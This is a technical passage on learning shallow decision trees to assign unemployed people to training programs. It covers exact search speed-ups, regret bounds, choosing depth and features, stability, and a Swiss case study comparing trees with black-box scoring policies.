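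The first saving is an upper bound that rules out splits without searching them. In the example with eight people, suppose the software has already found the tree that scores 91 and is now trying thresholds on past work. At 12 months the best total was 88. Moving the threshold to 18 months changes sides for only two people, those with 15 months of work. Each of them can add at most the difference between their highest and lowest scores, which is 12 − 11 = 1 for one and 10 − 9 = 1 for the other. The new total therefore cannot exceed 90. That is below 91, so the software skips the split. In general:

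new total ≤ old total + sum over the people who change sides of (highest score − lowest score)

The software works out each person's difference once, before the search begins, so the check costs almost nothing.

The formula also implies that extreme scores weaken the bound. The woman in the previous section with a course score of 314 months would raise the bound by about 300 whenever she moved to the other side of a split, so it would rule out hardly any splits. Cussens and colleagues simulated programs assigned at random, where entry probabilities are never tiny. Speed-ups may be smaller than theirs on office records with poor overlap.

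Caching is the second way to reduce computation. People aged 42 or under who worked 12 months or less form the same group whether the tree splits on age or work first. The software stores the best tree for each group and depth it has solved, up to a million trees, and reuses it if the same group and depth come up again.

The third saving is in sorting. The older package keeps a separate sorted list for every feature and updates all of them each time a person changes sides. When most features have no more than 30 distinct values, fastpolicytree keeps one list and re-sorts it for each feature. It sorts features with few values by counting sort, which tallies how many people have each value, and the others by radix sort, which orders numbers digit by digit. A binary feature needs no sorting, because each person goes straight to one side.

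| Features | People | Programs | Depth | policytree | fastpolicytree | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 continuous | 2,000 | 3 | 2 | 3.6 seconds | 0.57 seconds | 6-fold |
| 10 continuous | 2,000 | 2 | 3 | 9.27 hours | 46.8 minutes | 12-fold |
| 10 continuous | 2,000 | 3 | 3 | 12.06 hours | 14.4 minutes | 50-fold |
| 60 binary | 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 minutes | 0.21 seconds | 670-fold |
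| 60 binary | 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 40.86 minutes | 5.5 seconds | 450-fold |

Cussens and colleagues mistakenly describe the last row as a "449% speed-up", when it is about 450-fold. Their headline figure of nearly 50 comes from the third row. The benefit can vary considerably, as the second row shows. With two programs instead of three, fastpolicytree took three times as long, although the formula predicts that it should be slightly faster, probably because the bound excluded fewer splits for those scores.

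Finding the best depth-3 tree is now practical with binary or coarsely recorded features. With continuous features, doubling the sample from 1,000 to 2,000 people multiplied *fastpolicytree*'s running time by five, so a search with 10,000 people might take around ten hours. Cussens and colleagues give no timings for depth 4. The new package contains only the search, and in the package listing Cussens (2025) recommends using it alongside the older package.

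### Shortcuts and other exact methods

When a dataset is too large for exact search, an analyst can accept a tree that may not be the best or use a different exact method. All the options below start from the same table of scores.

| Method | Does it guarantee the best tree? |
|---|---|
| Rounding the features first | Yes, among trees with rounded thresholds |
| Skipping candidate splits | No |
| Limited look-ahead | No |
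| A second tree inside the leaves of the first | No, although each piece is the best of its kind |
| Coordinate descent | No |
| Mixed-integer programming | Yes, if the solver finishes |
| Dynamic programming | Yes, for the yes/no features supplied |

The policytree package can try splits only at every tenth person. This barely changes the value of the resulting policy. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, regret with 1,000 people was 0.127 with skipping and 0.128 without. Cussens and colleagues found that skipping typically changed estimated policy value by 0.003 to 0.005 with 1,000 people, and by amounts that rounded to zero with 10,000 or more. But skipping no longer saves much time at depth 2. With 100,000 people, 30 continuous features and 20 programs, policytree took 43.5 hours even with skipping, while fastpolicytree found the exact best tree in 11.6 hours.

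Rounding a feature, for instance to whole years of age, also reduces the number of possible splits, and it lets the analyst decide where the thresholds can fall. It seems the better choice for a public office, which is unlikely to want a threshold like 42.37 years. Rounding can also improve accuracy. *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2021) tested trees that choose among three dose ranges of warfarin, a blood thinner. In one setting, trees built on grouped values of age, height and weight gave 76% of new patients the right dose, against 73% for policytree with the raw values. The two did about equally well on the training data, so the extra thresholds probably let policytree fit noise.

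For a depth-3 tree, the policytree package can run an exact depth-2 search, keep only its first question, and then run a new depth-2 search on each side. This takes a few times as long as one depth-2 search. It solves the example with features A and B because a depth-2 tree can capture the gain. It can fail with three such features. If a program helps only people who are high on an odd number of them, no depth-2 tree gains anything, so the search again picks its first question by chance.

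**A second tree inside the first.** The analyst can instead keep the entire first tree and grow another exact tree inside each of its leaves. Two rounds at depth 2 give a tree of depth 4, a depth that exact search could rarely reach. Greedy search is the extreme case, with one question per round. But the first tree can't change later, even if its lower questions fit badly with the ones that follow. At depth 3, looking ahead always scores at least as well on the training data as adding one question to each leaf of a depth-2 tree, because both start with the same first question and looking ahead then finds the best possible continuation.

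Coordinate descent, which Amram, Dunn and Zhuo applied to policy trees in 2022, starts from a complete tree and improves one split at a time until no single change helps. *Prescribe-then-Select* (2025) describes the method as alternating between updating the splits and giving each leaf the program with the best total. Cussens and colleagues present coordinate descent as another implementation of exact search, but van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović (2023), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming*, class it as local search, which can stop at a tree that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

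In the example with A and B, suppose the method starts from a depth-2 tree whose three questions all concern irrelevant features. Replacing any one of them with a question about A or B gains nothing, so the method stops with a worthless tree. The usual remedy is to start from many random trees and keep the best result, which makes a bad outcome less likely but still possible. *Prescribe-then-Select* also trains several trees, but lets them vote on each case. Voting may well be more reliable, but an office can't fit dozens of trees on a printed card.

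In **mixed-integer programming**, the analyst describes the tree with yes/no variables, such as whether the second question is about age, with a threshold of 42, and gives them to a general-purpose solver. The solver tracks the best tree found so far and an upper limit on what any tree could score. When that tree's score equals the limit, the solver has proved that the tree is optimal. If time runs out first, the gap between the two is the most by which another tree could beat it. None of the shortcuts provides this information.

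This approach is slow. Zhou and colleagues' version took three hours to find a depth-2 tree for 500 people with ten features and three programs, while their recursive search took less than a second for 1,000 people. Of the 2,045 variables in the 500-person problem, 2,000 only recorded which of the four leaves each person was in. Jo and colleagues shrink the problem by treating people with identical features as one unit. In their warfarin tests, with 3,000 patients and mostly binary features, the solver took roughly 100 seconds to prove depth-2 trees optimal. It never finished at depth 3 or 4 within the four-hour limit, though the optimality gaps were below 20%. The deeper trees it had found by then still gave more new patients the right dose than the depth-2 trees did, so a deeper tree can be the better choice even without proof that it is optimal.

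Jo and colleagues use a solver mainly because it can handle extra requirements, such as a cap on the share of people who enter a program or a limit on the difference in outcomes between groups. The simple recursion doesn't work with these requirements because the two sides of the tree are no longer separate problems. If the course has 100 places, for example, the best tree for the left side depends on how many places the right side has taken.

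STreeD, by van der Linden and colleagues, uses dynamic programming. Like fastpolicytree, it solves subgroups recursively and reuses the results. Every feature must be a yes/no question, so the analyst first has to turn age into questions such as "over 40?" and "over 50?". The resulting tree is guaranteed to be the best only among trees that use those thresholds.

Van der Linden and colleagues also prove exactly which objectives and constraints leave the two sides of a split separable. Improving one side must always improve the combined result, and a subtree that violates a constraint must never be part of the best tree. A minimum leaf size satisfies the second condition, because adding questions above a leaf that is too small does not make it larger. For harder requirements, such as fairness between groups, STreeD can keep several candidate trees for each subgroup instead of one, discarding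 only those that another candidate beats outright. This lets it handle some requirements that would otherwise need a solver.

They report that STreeD found the same policy trees as Jo and colleagues' solver and Zhou and colleagues' exact search, but orders of magnitude faster. Their comparison came out two years before fastpolicytree, which Cussens and colleagues timed only against policytree, so neither paper shows whether STreeD or fastpolicytree is faster.

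### Trees that estimate outcomes as they grow

Some older methods, called "prescriptive trees", do not use a table of scores. They estimate outcomes inside the tree by comparing people in the same leaf who entered different programs. Jo and colleagues examine two of these methods, by Kallus (2017) and Bertsimas and colleagues (2019), and show that they can choose the wrong tree even when the search is perfect.

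In their example, half of the patients are sick. Doctors treated 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy.

| | Outcome without treatment | Outcome with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Sick | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The best rule is to treat only the sick, which gives an average outcome of 0.6. A tree that splits on a coin flip has equal numbers of healthy and sick patients in each leaf. But 90% of the untreated patients are healthy, so the untreated average 0.9, while the treated, who are mostly sick, average 0.26. Kallus's method therefore assigns nobody to treatment and estimates an average outcome of 0.9, when the true value is 0.5. It selects this tree over the correct one, which it accurately estimates at 0.6. More data would not help, because the error comes from comparing unlike patients within a leaf.

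The method is valid if, within every leaf, past treatment was unrelated to the patients' features. This holds in a randomized trial, but with other records the tree may have to be very deep for it to hold. Bertsimas and colleagues add a penalty for leaves in which outcomes vary a lot, which can correct the error in the example above. The penalty doesn't help if one result of the coin flip also raises patients' outcomes by 1, with or without treatment. Splitting on the coin then makes outcomes within each leaf more alike, so the method chooses that split however large the penalty is.

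The warfarin tests show the same pattern. When past doses were random, Kallus's method did about as well as trees built on doubly robust scores. When past doses depended on the patients' features, the score-based trees gave nearly 80% of new patients the right dose, compared with 51% for Kallus's trees and 48% for Bertsimas and colleagues'. Giving everyone the same dose would have been right for 63%. The solver had proved Kallus's trees optimal for their own objective, so their shortfall did not come from the search. It had not finished with Bertsimas and colleagues' method, so some of that method's shortfall may come from the incomplete search.

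## Why a shallow tree gives up value, and how to choose its depth and features

An exact search finds the best tree of a given depth, but even that tree puts some people in the wrong program. In the example with eight job-seekers, it fell one month short of the possible 92 because one person in a leaf of three would have done better without the course.

### What a leaf loses

Everyone in a leaf gets the same program. The leaf therefore loses the gap between each person's best program and the program that is best for the group on average:

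loss in a leaf = E[max over d of μ_d(X)] − max over d of E[μ_d(X)]

Both averages cover the people in that leaf. The tree's loss is the average of its leaves' losses, weighted by the share of people in each leaf. A leaf's loss is zero if one program is best for everyone in it.

Suppose two features, X1 and X2, are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a program changes a person's outcome by X1 − X2. The ideal rule treats everyone whose X1 is greater than their X2. The average distance between two such numbers is 1/3, and the program helps half the population, so this rule gains 1/6, or about 0.167, per person. Treating everybody or nobody gains nothing on average.

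A depth-1 tree can treat the people with X1 above 0.5. They are half the population and their average effect is 0.25, so the tree gains 0.125, which is 75% of the ideal gain. It wrongly treats someone with an X1 of 0.6 and an X2 of 0.9, and wrongly leaves out someone with an X1 of 0.4 and an X2 of 0.1.

A depth-2 tree can split on X1 first and then use a different threshold for X2 on each side. Among people with X1 below 0.5, X1 averages 0.25, so the tree treats those with X2 below 0.25. Among the rest, X1 averages 0.75, so the threshold for X2 is 0.75. This tree gains 0.156, or 94% of the ideal. A depth-3 tree can use its first two levels to cut X1 into quarters and its third to set a threshold for X2 in each quarter, at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. It gains 0.164, or 98%.

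These trees lose 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64 of the ideal gain, and no other trees of the same depth do better. The population can be drawn as a square, with the ideal rule's boundary along its diagonal. Each question adds a horizontal or vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at most once. A depth-k tree has at most 2^k − 1 questions, so it cuts the diagonal into at most 2^k pieces. A leaf that contains a piece of width a also contains the a-by-a square around it, where any single program loses a³/6. The total loss is smallest, at 4^(−k)/6, when the diagonal is cut into 2^k equal pieces.

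### When many features matter

Two relevant features make an easy case. Suppose instead that the effect is the sum of several features minus the sum of equally many others, all independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best trees then achieve these shares of the ideal gain:

| Features that matter | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 94% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 67% | 80% |
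| 10 | 34% | 43% | 51% |

The trees' absolute gains are no smaller than before, but the ideal gain rises from 0.167 with two features to 0.233 with four and 0.366 with ten. A depth-3 tree uses at most three features to assign each person, so if ten features matter, at least seven go unused for each person.

Each extra question also helps less when more features matter. A tree needs its leaves mainly near the boundary where the best program changes. With s features, this boundary has s − 1 dimensions (a line when s = 2), so covering it with boxes of width h takes about h^(−(s−1)) leaves. These boxes hold a share of the population proportional to h, and the people in them who are assigned to the wrong program lose about h each, so the total loss is around h². With L leaves, the loss shrinks roughly like L^(−2/(s−1)). One more question doubles the number of leaves, which removes three quarters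 of the remaining loss if two features matter, but only about 14% if ten do.

Trees that predict outcomes have a similar weakness. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2026), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, cite a 2022 result by Tan and colleagues that regression trees are inefficient at estimating effects that add up across features, whatever method chooses the splits. A shallow tree can still lose no value when effects jump at a few thresholds, as in the earlier example with features A and B, where a depth-2 tree treats exactly the people who benefit.

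### Three sources of loss

The ideal rule knows the true averages and can use every feature. A learned tree falls short of it for three reasons, and the losses add up:

- Feature loss: the office bars some features, so even an unlimited rule based on the others would misplace people.
- Depth loss: the tree asks too few questions about the permitted features.
- Regret: the search uses estimated scores from limited data, so it may miss the best tree of its depth.

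If the office may not use X2 in the example above, no rule can gain more than 0.125, regardless of how many times it splits on X1 or how much data the office has.

A black-box scoring policy that uses every feature has no feature loss or depth loss, but it is more exposed to estimation error. Suppose each person's estimated effect equals X1 − X2 plus an independent, normally distributed error. The black-box policy treats everyone with a positive estimate, and its true gain depends on the size of the errors:

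| Standard deviation of the error | True gain of the black-box policy | Share of the ideal gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.162 | 97% |
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.106 | 64% |

With a standard deviation of 0.25, the black-box policy does worse than the best depth-2 tree. At 0.5, it does worse than a tree with a single question. Yet if we judged the policy by its own estimates, its gain would appear to be about 0.26, which is more than the ideal rule achieves.

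A tree learned from the same estimates averages the errors within each leaf. With 2,000 people and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average error in each half of the population is typically about 0.016, while the average effects are −0.25 and +0.25. The tree will almost certainly choose the right program on each side. Its threshold may be off, but a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.5 lowers the policy's value by only 0.005. Athey and Wager credit Kitagawa and Tetenov with the insight that data can be good enough to find a nearly best policy within a class, even when they are too poor to estimate everyone's effect accurately.

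The example favors the tree by making the errors independent. Real models tend to make similar errors for similar people. If the model overestimates the effect for a whole leaf, averaging will not correct the error, and both policies will treat people they should not.

### How regret depends on depth

The theory measures the complexity of a policy class by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of people for whom the class could produce every possible pattern of assignments to two programs. For example, a depth-1 tree with one feature has a VC dimension of 2. It can produce all four patterns for two people, but with three people it can't assign the one with the middle feature value to one program and the other two people to the other.

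It is the complexity term in the bound on regret that Athey and Wager prove for two programs, so regret is of order √(VC/n). Besides overlap, no unmeasured confounding and cross-fitted doubly robust scores, the result requires the following:

- The mean squared errors of the outcome model and the entry model, multiplied together, shrink faster than 1/n.
- The VC dimension grows more slowly than √n.
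- The search finds the exact best policy, so the guarantee does not cover greedy trees.

Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound for known assignment probabilities holds at every sample size, while this bound holds only for large enough samples. Athey and Wager also show that no method can improve on this order in the hardest problems, where effects are about the size of 1/√n. When effects are much smaller, choosing wrongly loses almost nothing, and when they are much larger, whom to treat soon becomes obvious and regret can fall faster. In their simulations with ten features, depth-2 trees improved steadily with sample size when the effect varied smoothly. When the effect jumped between −0.5 and +0.5, the trees improved abruptly between 2,000 and 4,000 people, because the search began to find splits near the jumps reliably only in that range.

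Zhou and colleagues extend the guarantee to any number of programs, assuming bounded outcomes and the same condition on the product of the two models' errors. With P features, D programs and depth k, counted without the layer of leaves, their bound on regret is proportional to

[√((2^(k+1) − 1) log P + 2^(k+1) log D) + (4/3)(k+1)^(1/4) √(2^(k+1) − 1)] × √(V*/n)

V* is the largest average squared difference between the same person's scores under two trees in the class. With 30 features and four programs, the part in square brackets is 6.7 at depth 1, 10.6 at depth 2 and 15.9 at depth 3. Each extra level raises the bound by about half, so keeping the bound constant requires more than twice as many records. Doubling the features to 60 raises the depth-2 bound by only 4%.

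These comparisons are more useful than the bound. The full version in the paper includes the term 435.2 × √(V*/n). With 10,000 records and a V* of 100 (a typical difference of 10 months), this term alone is about 44 months, which is longer than the whole 24-month period. Zhou and colleagues note that the constants could be tighter, but an office still can't use the bound to decide whether it has enough data.

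The theory also doesn't set a practical limit on depth. According to *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025), which extends the regret bounds to another welfare criterion, the VC dimension of trees with depth k and P features grows roughly like 2^k log P, so the depth can increase with the logarithm of the number of records, n. If we ignore constants, keeping the dimension below √n would allow a depth of about four questions with 10,000 records and 30 features.

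Regret bounds compare a tree with others of the same depth, so they leave out depth loss. Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, put both parts in one inequality, but for trees that predict. For an exact regression tree with at most L leaves, they show that, up to constants,

excess error ≤ error of the best possible L-leaf tree + L log(nP)/n

Excess error is the squared error beyond that of a perfect predictor. More leaves reduce the first term and increase the second. If the analyst knew the best splits in advance, the second term would be about L/n, so searching for them adds only the logarithmic factor. The result holds without a limit on depth or a minimum leaf size. For classification trees, the second term is √(L log(nP)/n) in general, and smaller when few cases are almost equally likely to belong to either class.

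The number of leaves worth having depends on how fast the first term falls as the number of leaves, L, grows. For smooth functions of s features, Xu and colleagues bound this term by a multiple of L^(−2/s). Halving the bound takes twice as many leaves if two features matter, which adds one level of questions to the tree. If ten features matter, it takes 32 times as many leaves, which adds five levels.

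None of these inequalities covers policies. The classification result comes closest, since searching for a two-program policy is equivalent to a weighted vote, but it assumes correct labels with equal weights instead of estimated scores. The same trade-off should hold for policy trees, though the rates can differ. In the diagonal example, the loss falls like 1/L², faster than the 1/L regression bound, because a policy has to be precise only near the boundary.

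### Choosing the depth

The training data can't settle the depth. Any depth-2 tree becomes a depth-3 tree if the analyst adds questions that change nothing, so the best depth-3 tree always scores at least as well on the data that produced it. Athey and Wager recommend cross-validation:

1. Divide the records into ten groups.
2. For each depth, learn a tree from nine groups and average the doubly robust scores of its assignments in the tenth.
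3. Repeat until each group has been the tenth once, and choose the depth with the highest overall average.

In the GAIN data on welfare recipients, trees were compared after subtracting a cost of $140 a quarter for treatment, so that treating everyone would gain roughly nothing. The estimated difference in average quarterly income, net of this cost, between following a tree and doing the opposite for everyone was $98 at depth 2 and $65 at depth 1, each with a standard error of $26. An unrestricted causal forest reached $95. Recalculating the scores with the true assignment probabilities in each county lowered the two trees' figures to $81 and $50, so the first estimates were somewhat optimistic, but the depth-2 tree still did better.

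The two standard errors don't show how certain the $33 difference between the trees is. Only people whom the trees assign differently contribute to that difference, and the trees assign about three quarters of the registrants the same way. An office that prefers the shorter tree unless the longer one is clearly better should calculate the standard error of the difference.

Another approach subtracts a penalty for complexity. Xu and colleagues show that a fixed penalty per leaf automatically gives a regression tree a nearly optimal number of leaves. For classification, the best penalty can grow more slowly than the number of leaves, depending on how often the classes are almost equally likely.

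For policies, Ai, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare*, combine cross-validation with a penalty. Their method takes a sequence of ever larger policy classes, which could be trees of depth 1, 2, 3 and so on. It selects the class ℓ with the highest value of

average held-out value − (log ℓ)/√n

The method covers two programs and observational data, and it allows aims other than simple averages, such as reducing inequality. Ai and colleagues prove that its expected loss relative to the best policy of any complexity is close to the smallest sum of approximation error and estimation error among the classes. Approximation error corresponds to depth loss here, and estimation error to regret.

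The penalty's dollar value depends on the unit in which the analyst records income. With GAIN's 19,170 records, moving from the first class to the second raises the penalty by 0.005, which is $5 if income is in thousands of dollars and half a cent if it is in dollars. Ai and colleagues show that the penalty is unnecessary when the list of classes is finite, apart from a small extra term in the guarantee. So an office comparing three or four depths can use plain cross-validation.

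Ai and colleagues' method keeps one of the policies from the cross-validation rounds, the one with the highest held-out value, as the final tree. Most analysts would want to relearn the tree from all the records after choosing a depth, but Ai and colleagues warn that this can break their guarantee, because the best class for part of the data may not be the best after relearning. With ten groups, the policy they keep was already learned from 90% of the records, so the office gives up little by following their advice.

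### Choosing the features

An analyst should usually include a feature when estimating the scores, even if the tree is not allowed to split on it. In the GAIN data, the evaluators offered the program to 81% of white registrants and 76% of the others. Without the program, white registrants averaged $900 a quarter and the others $790. Race predicts both program entry and income, so leaving it out could bias the scores, just as leaving out the county could. Race and gender were not legal grounds for assignment, so Athey and Wager used them to estimate the scores and then withheld them from the tree search. They can still have some influence on the tree through other features that stand in for them, and ensuring equal access may require a separate adjustment.

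Features that people can easily change are also poor choices. If a tree sends everyone without a written CV to a popular course, some applicants will stop mentioning theirs. The policy's value was estimated from records made before anyone had this incentive, so the estimate no longer applies. Age and officially recorded employment are harder to change, although someone just below a threshold of 12 months' work might still delay or extend a job.

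A subjective rating, such as a caseworker's rating of motivation, may be useful in the scores because it can explain who entered which program. But two caseworkers may rate the same person differently, and if the tree uses the rating, a caseworker who knows the tree can pick the rating that leads to a preferred program. Assignments would then depend on the caseworker's discretion, even though the office appears to follow a fixed rule.

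Excluding a feature may not reduce the gain of a very shallow tree but can reduce that of a deeper one. In the diagonal example, barring X2 has no effect at depth 1, because one question about X1 does just as well. At depth 2 it lowers the gain by a fifth, from 0.156 to 0.125. An office can estimate this loss by running the cross-validation with and without the feature. The bound above gives little statistical reason to drop legitimate features.

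### When small changes in the data change the tree

Two trees can have the same value and still assign many people differently. In the diagonal example, treating people with X1 above 0.5 and treating people with X2 below 0.5 each gain 0.125, but the two rules give different assignments to half the population. A few records can determine which rule the search selects. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that imprecise value estimates cause the ranking of candidate rules to vary from sample to sample.

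In the GAIN data, for example, the best depth-1 tree gave the program to high-school graduates. When Athey and Wager left out one tenth of the records at a time, six of the ten trees followed the same rule, but the other four gave the program to people with children. The depth-2 tree used each of these rules for a different part of the population, and its assignments were more stable. A deeper tree can therefore be more stable than a shallower one when two rules for the shallower tree have nearly equal value. The same pattern appears in the diagonal example, where the best depth-2 tree that starts with X1 and the best that starts with X2 give different assignments to only a quarter of the population.

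Barnhard, Opocher and Singh (2026), in *Stable Policy Learning*, propose averaging to reduce this instability. Their procedure draws many subsamples from an experiment, learns a yes-or-no treatment rule from each, and applies every rule to each person. The share of rules that assign a person to treatment becomes that person's probability of treatment. If 63 of 100 rules assign someone to treatment, that person enters the program with a probability of 63%.

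Averaging does not change the expected policy value, because value is linear in these probabilities, but it makes the value vary less from one experiment to another. Replacing one record can affect only the votes of subsamples that include it. When the procedure uses every possible subsample of m of the n records, a fraction m/n of them include that record, so the policy value changes by at most m/n times the average absolute effect. In the diagonal example, with subsamples of one tenth of the records, the change is at most 0.033.

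The comparison is with a rule learned from one subsample, which may be worse than a rule learned from all the records. Smaller subsamples give steadier but less accurate policies. Barnhard and colleagues conclude that subsampling can be worthwhile in small experiments if accuracy improves slowly with more data and the agency cares a lot about avoiding a bad policy from an unlucky sample. Their theory covers randomized experiments with two programs.

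The average is usually not a readable tree, because a hundred trees with different features and thresholds divide people into far too many groups for a printed card. Averaging just the two depth-1 rules from the diagonal example does give a readable tree, with four leaves in which the probability of treatment is 0, 50%, 50% or 100%. Treating everyone who gets a majority of yes votes would not make the rule shorter, and Barnhard and colleagues warn that it can destroy the stability. If 51 trees use the X1 rule and 49 use the X2 rule, the majority vote follows the X1 rule, and switching two trees from X1 to X2 would reassign half the population.

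An office that needs a single tree can still check it by relearning it on many subsamples and recording how often each person's program changes. If several trees perform almost equally well, the office can choose among them on other grounds, such as whose features are hardest to manipulate.

Cattaneo and colleagues prove limits for a different method, causal trees that choose one split at a time to estimate effects. Even in a randomized experiment where the effect is the same for everyone, the largest error anywhere in such a tree can shrink more slowly than any power of n, because greedy splitting often cuts off a tiny group whose estimated effect is mostly noise. Using separate data to choose the splits and estimate the effects barely helps. The average error can still be small. Policy value is also an average, so assigning the wrong program to a tiny leaf lowers an exact policy tree's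 value only slightly. The mistake still matters a great deal to the people in that leaf, which is another reason to set a minimum leaf size.

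## Measuring a tree against a black-box scoring policy

In the diagonal example, we could compare the true gains of the tree and the black-box policy because we had invented the effects. An office has to estimate both gains from its records, and the easiest way to do this makes the black box look better than it is.

### How to run the test

A sound test divides the records into three groups of people:

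1. The analyst trains the score models on the first group.
2. The analyst scores the second group with these models and searches for the best tree. Every rule in the comparison has to be final at this point. The black-box policy needs no search, only the models from step 1.
3. For the third group, the analyst calculates doubly robust scores, looks up which program each rule would assign to each person, and averages the scores for those programs.

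If Γᵢ(d) is person i's doubly robust score for program d, the estimated value of a policy over n test people is

V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ Γᵢ(π(Xᵢ))

Its standard error is the standard deviation of these n scores divided by √n.

As with trees of different depths, comparing two policies requires the standard error of the difference in their values, calculated from each person's difference in scores. Suppose the scores of 10,000 test people have a standard deviation of 20 months under each policy. Each policy's estimated value then has a standard error of 0.2 months, and treating the two estimates as independent would give a standard error of 0.28 months for the difference. But if the policies make the same assignment for 90% of the people, and the score differences for the other 10% have a standard deviation of 28 months, the correct standard error is only 0.09 months.

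A three-way split can leave very few participants from a small program in each part. *Double Machine Learning based Program Evaluation under Unconfoundedness* (Knaus, 2020) instead uses cross-validation with five groups. This gives more precise estimates, but they apply to the learning procedure rather than to any one tree, because the five trees can differ from each other and from the tree learned from all the records. To estimate the value of the tree on its printed card, an office needs a separate test group.

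A policy value needs something to compare it with, and each benchmark answers a different question:

| Benchmark | How to estimate its value | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Past assignments | Average the test group's actual outcomes | The whole gain over current practice |
| Random assignment | Average each program's scores, then weight the programs by their current shares | Whether caseworkers already match people to programs |
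| Best single program | Average everyone's scores for that program | The targeting gain |
| Black-box policy | Average the test scores of the programs it picks | The price of a readable rule |

The gain in the first comparison can come entirely from closing a harmful program or expanding a good one, without any targeting. This gain is usually the largest, which makes the comparison the most tempting one to publish. The analyst should choose the best single program before looking at the test group, because picking the highest of several estimated averages has the same problem, on a smaller scale, as picking the highest of several scores.

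### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose a computer course and a vocational course are equally good for a job-seeker. Her score for each course has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 month. The black-box policy picks the course with the higher score, which is the one with the higher error.

The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The two errors average zero and are 1.13 months apart on average, so the chosen score is too high by about 0.56 months on average (exactly 1/√π), even though the two programs are equally good for her. With three equally good programs the excess is 0.85 months, and with six it is 1.27 months.

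If one of two programs is really better by δ months, and each error has a standard deviation of σ, the average excess is

√2 × σ × φ(δ / (√2 σ))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With σ = 1, the excess falls from 0.56 months at δ = 0 to 0.44 at δ = 1, 0.21 at δ = 2 and 0.06 at δ = 3. So the exaggeration is worst when the programs are nearly equal and there is little to gain from targeting. An error that raises both scores equally does no harm, since it doesn't affect the choice. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess at δ = 0 is half as large.

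Individual estimates can contain very large errors. When Knaus estimated individual effects for the same people whose outcomes he had used to train the model, the effects ranged from −209 to +165 months, although the period studied was only 31 months long. Predictions for people left out of the training were much better, but some were still below −31, which is impossible. To deal with this, he developed the normalised doubly robust learner, one of the methods in Hatamyar and Kreif's simulations.

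Testing the black box on new people does not by itself remove the exaggeration. If a forest overestimates the benefit of the vocational course for 45-year-old clerks, it will also do so for a new clerk of that age. The policy will assign her to the course, and a test that uses the forest's own scores will count the overestimate as a gain.

The test needs new outcomes as well as new people. Doubly robust scores use new outcomes in their correction term. Some clerks in the test group did take the vocational course, and their actual results correct the average as long as the entry probabilities are right. Another option is to train fresh models on the test group, as Amram, Dunn and Zhuo did in 2022. If the errors in the new scores are independent of the errors that determined the policy's choice, the new errors average zero for whichever program the policy picked. Neither method removes the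 error caused by hidden confounding.

### Swiss job-seekers in 2003

Bearth and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of policy. They use records of people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They keep only the German-speaking cantons to avoid problems with overlap.

People who find work quickly never enter a program, so a simple comparison would make "no program" look too good. Bearth and colleagues therefore predict a start date for everyone who did not enter a program and drop those who already had a job by that date. This leaves 64,262 people. The six options are no program, job-search assistance, a vocational course, a computer course, a language course and an employment program. The outcome is the number of months in work during the 31 months after the start date.

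They train a modified causal forest on 40% of the sample, use another 40% to calculate outcome-model scores and learn the trees, and test on the remaining 20%. Trimming for overlap leaves 11,860 people in the test group. The depth-3 tree can use age, past earnings and whether the person has a degree. A second version can also use gender and nationality.

The table gives the average months in work under each policy, for the whole period and for two later windows.

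| Policy | Months 1–31 | Months 13–24 | Months 20–31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' assignments | 14.528 | 6.232 | 6.563 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.873 | 7.734 | 7.756 |
| Tree without gender and nationality | 17.882 | 7.782 | 7.872 |
| Tree with gender and nationality | 17.909 | 7.795 | 7.878 |
| Black box | 18.174 | 7.921 | 8.001 |

Over the whole period, the tree without gender and nationality gains 3.35 months over the caseworkers and the black box gains 3.65, so the tree keeps 92% of the black box's gain. Sending everyone to the computer course also keeps 92%, so this figure is not strong evidence for the tree.

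The tree's targeting gain is only 3% of the black box's. Compared with sending everyone to the computer course, the black box adds 0.301 months per person, or about nine days, while the tree adds 0.009 months, or about a quarter of a day. The tree moves 11.5% of people to the vocational course, and they gain an average of 0.08 months. The black box moves 37% of people away from the computer course, with an apparent gain of 0.8 months each.

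The gain over the caseworkers also can't be achieved at current capacity. All the simulated policies put everyone in a program, but only 25.5% of the test group had entered any program and only 1.4% had taken a computer course.

The tree captures a larger share of the black box's targeting gain in the later windows, 26% in months 13–24 and 47% in months 20–31. People search less for work while they are in a course, and Bearth and colleagues suggest that this "lock-in" effect is stronger for the vocational course. The first year therefore favors the computer course for nearly everyone. By the final window, the two courses are closer, and the tree sends 56% of people to the vocational course. An office that counts only the later months would find targeting more worthwhile, but would ignore the work people missed during the course.

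The tree falls short of the black box partly because it uses fewer features. The forest uses more than 40, including details of the previous job and of the caseworker, while the tree is limited to three. Adding gender and nationality raises the tree's targeting gain over the whole period from 0.009 to 0.036 months, which is 12% of the black box's gain. An analyst could separate the effect of having fewer features from the effect of limited depth by comparing the tree with an unrestricted rule that uses the same three features. Bearth and colleagues don't include such a rule, but they do test adjustments that make the assignments less dependent on gender and nationality. These adjustments barely change the tree's value.

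The black box's own value of 18.17 appears to include the exaggeration described above. In a footnote, Bearth and colleagues explain that nobody could gain by moving from the black box's assignment to the tree's, because the black box gives everyone their best program. This is certain only if the same scores are used to choose the program and to measure the result.

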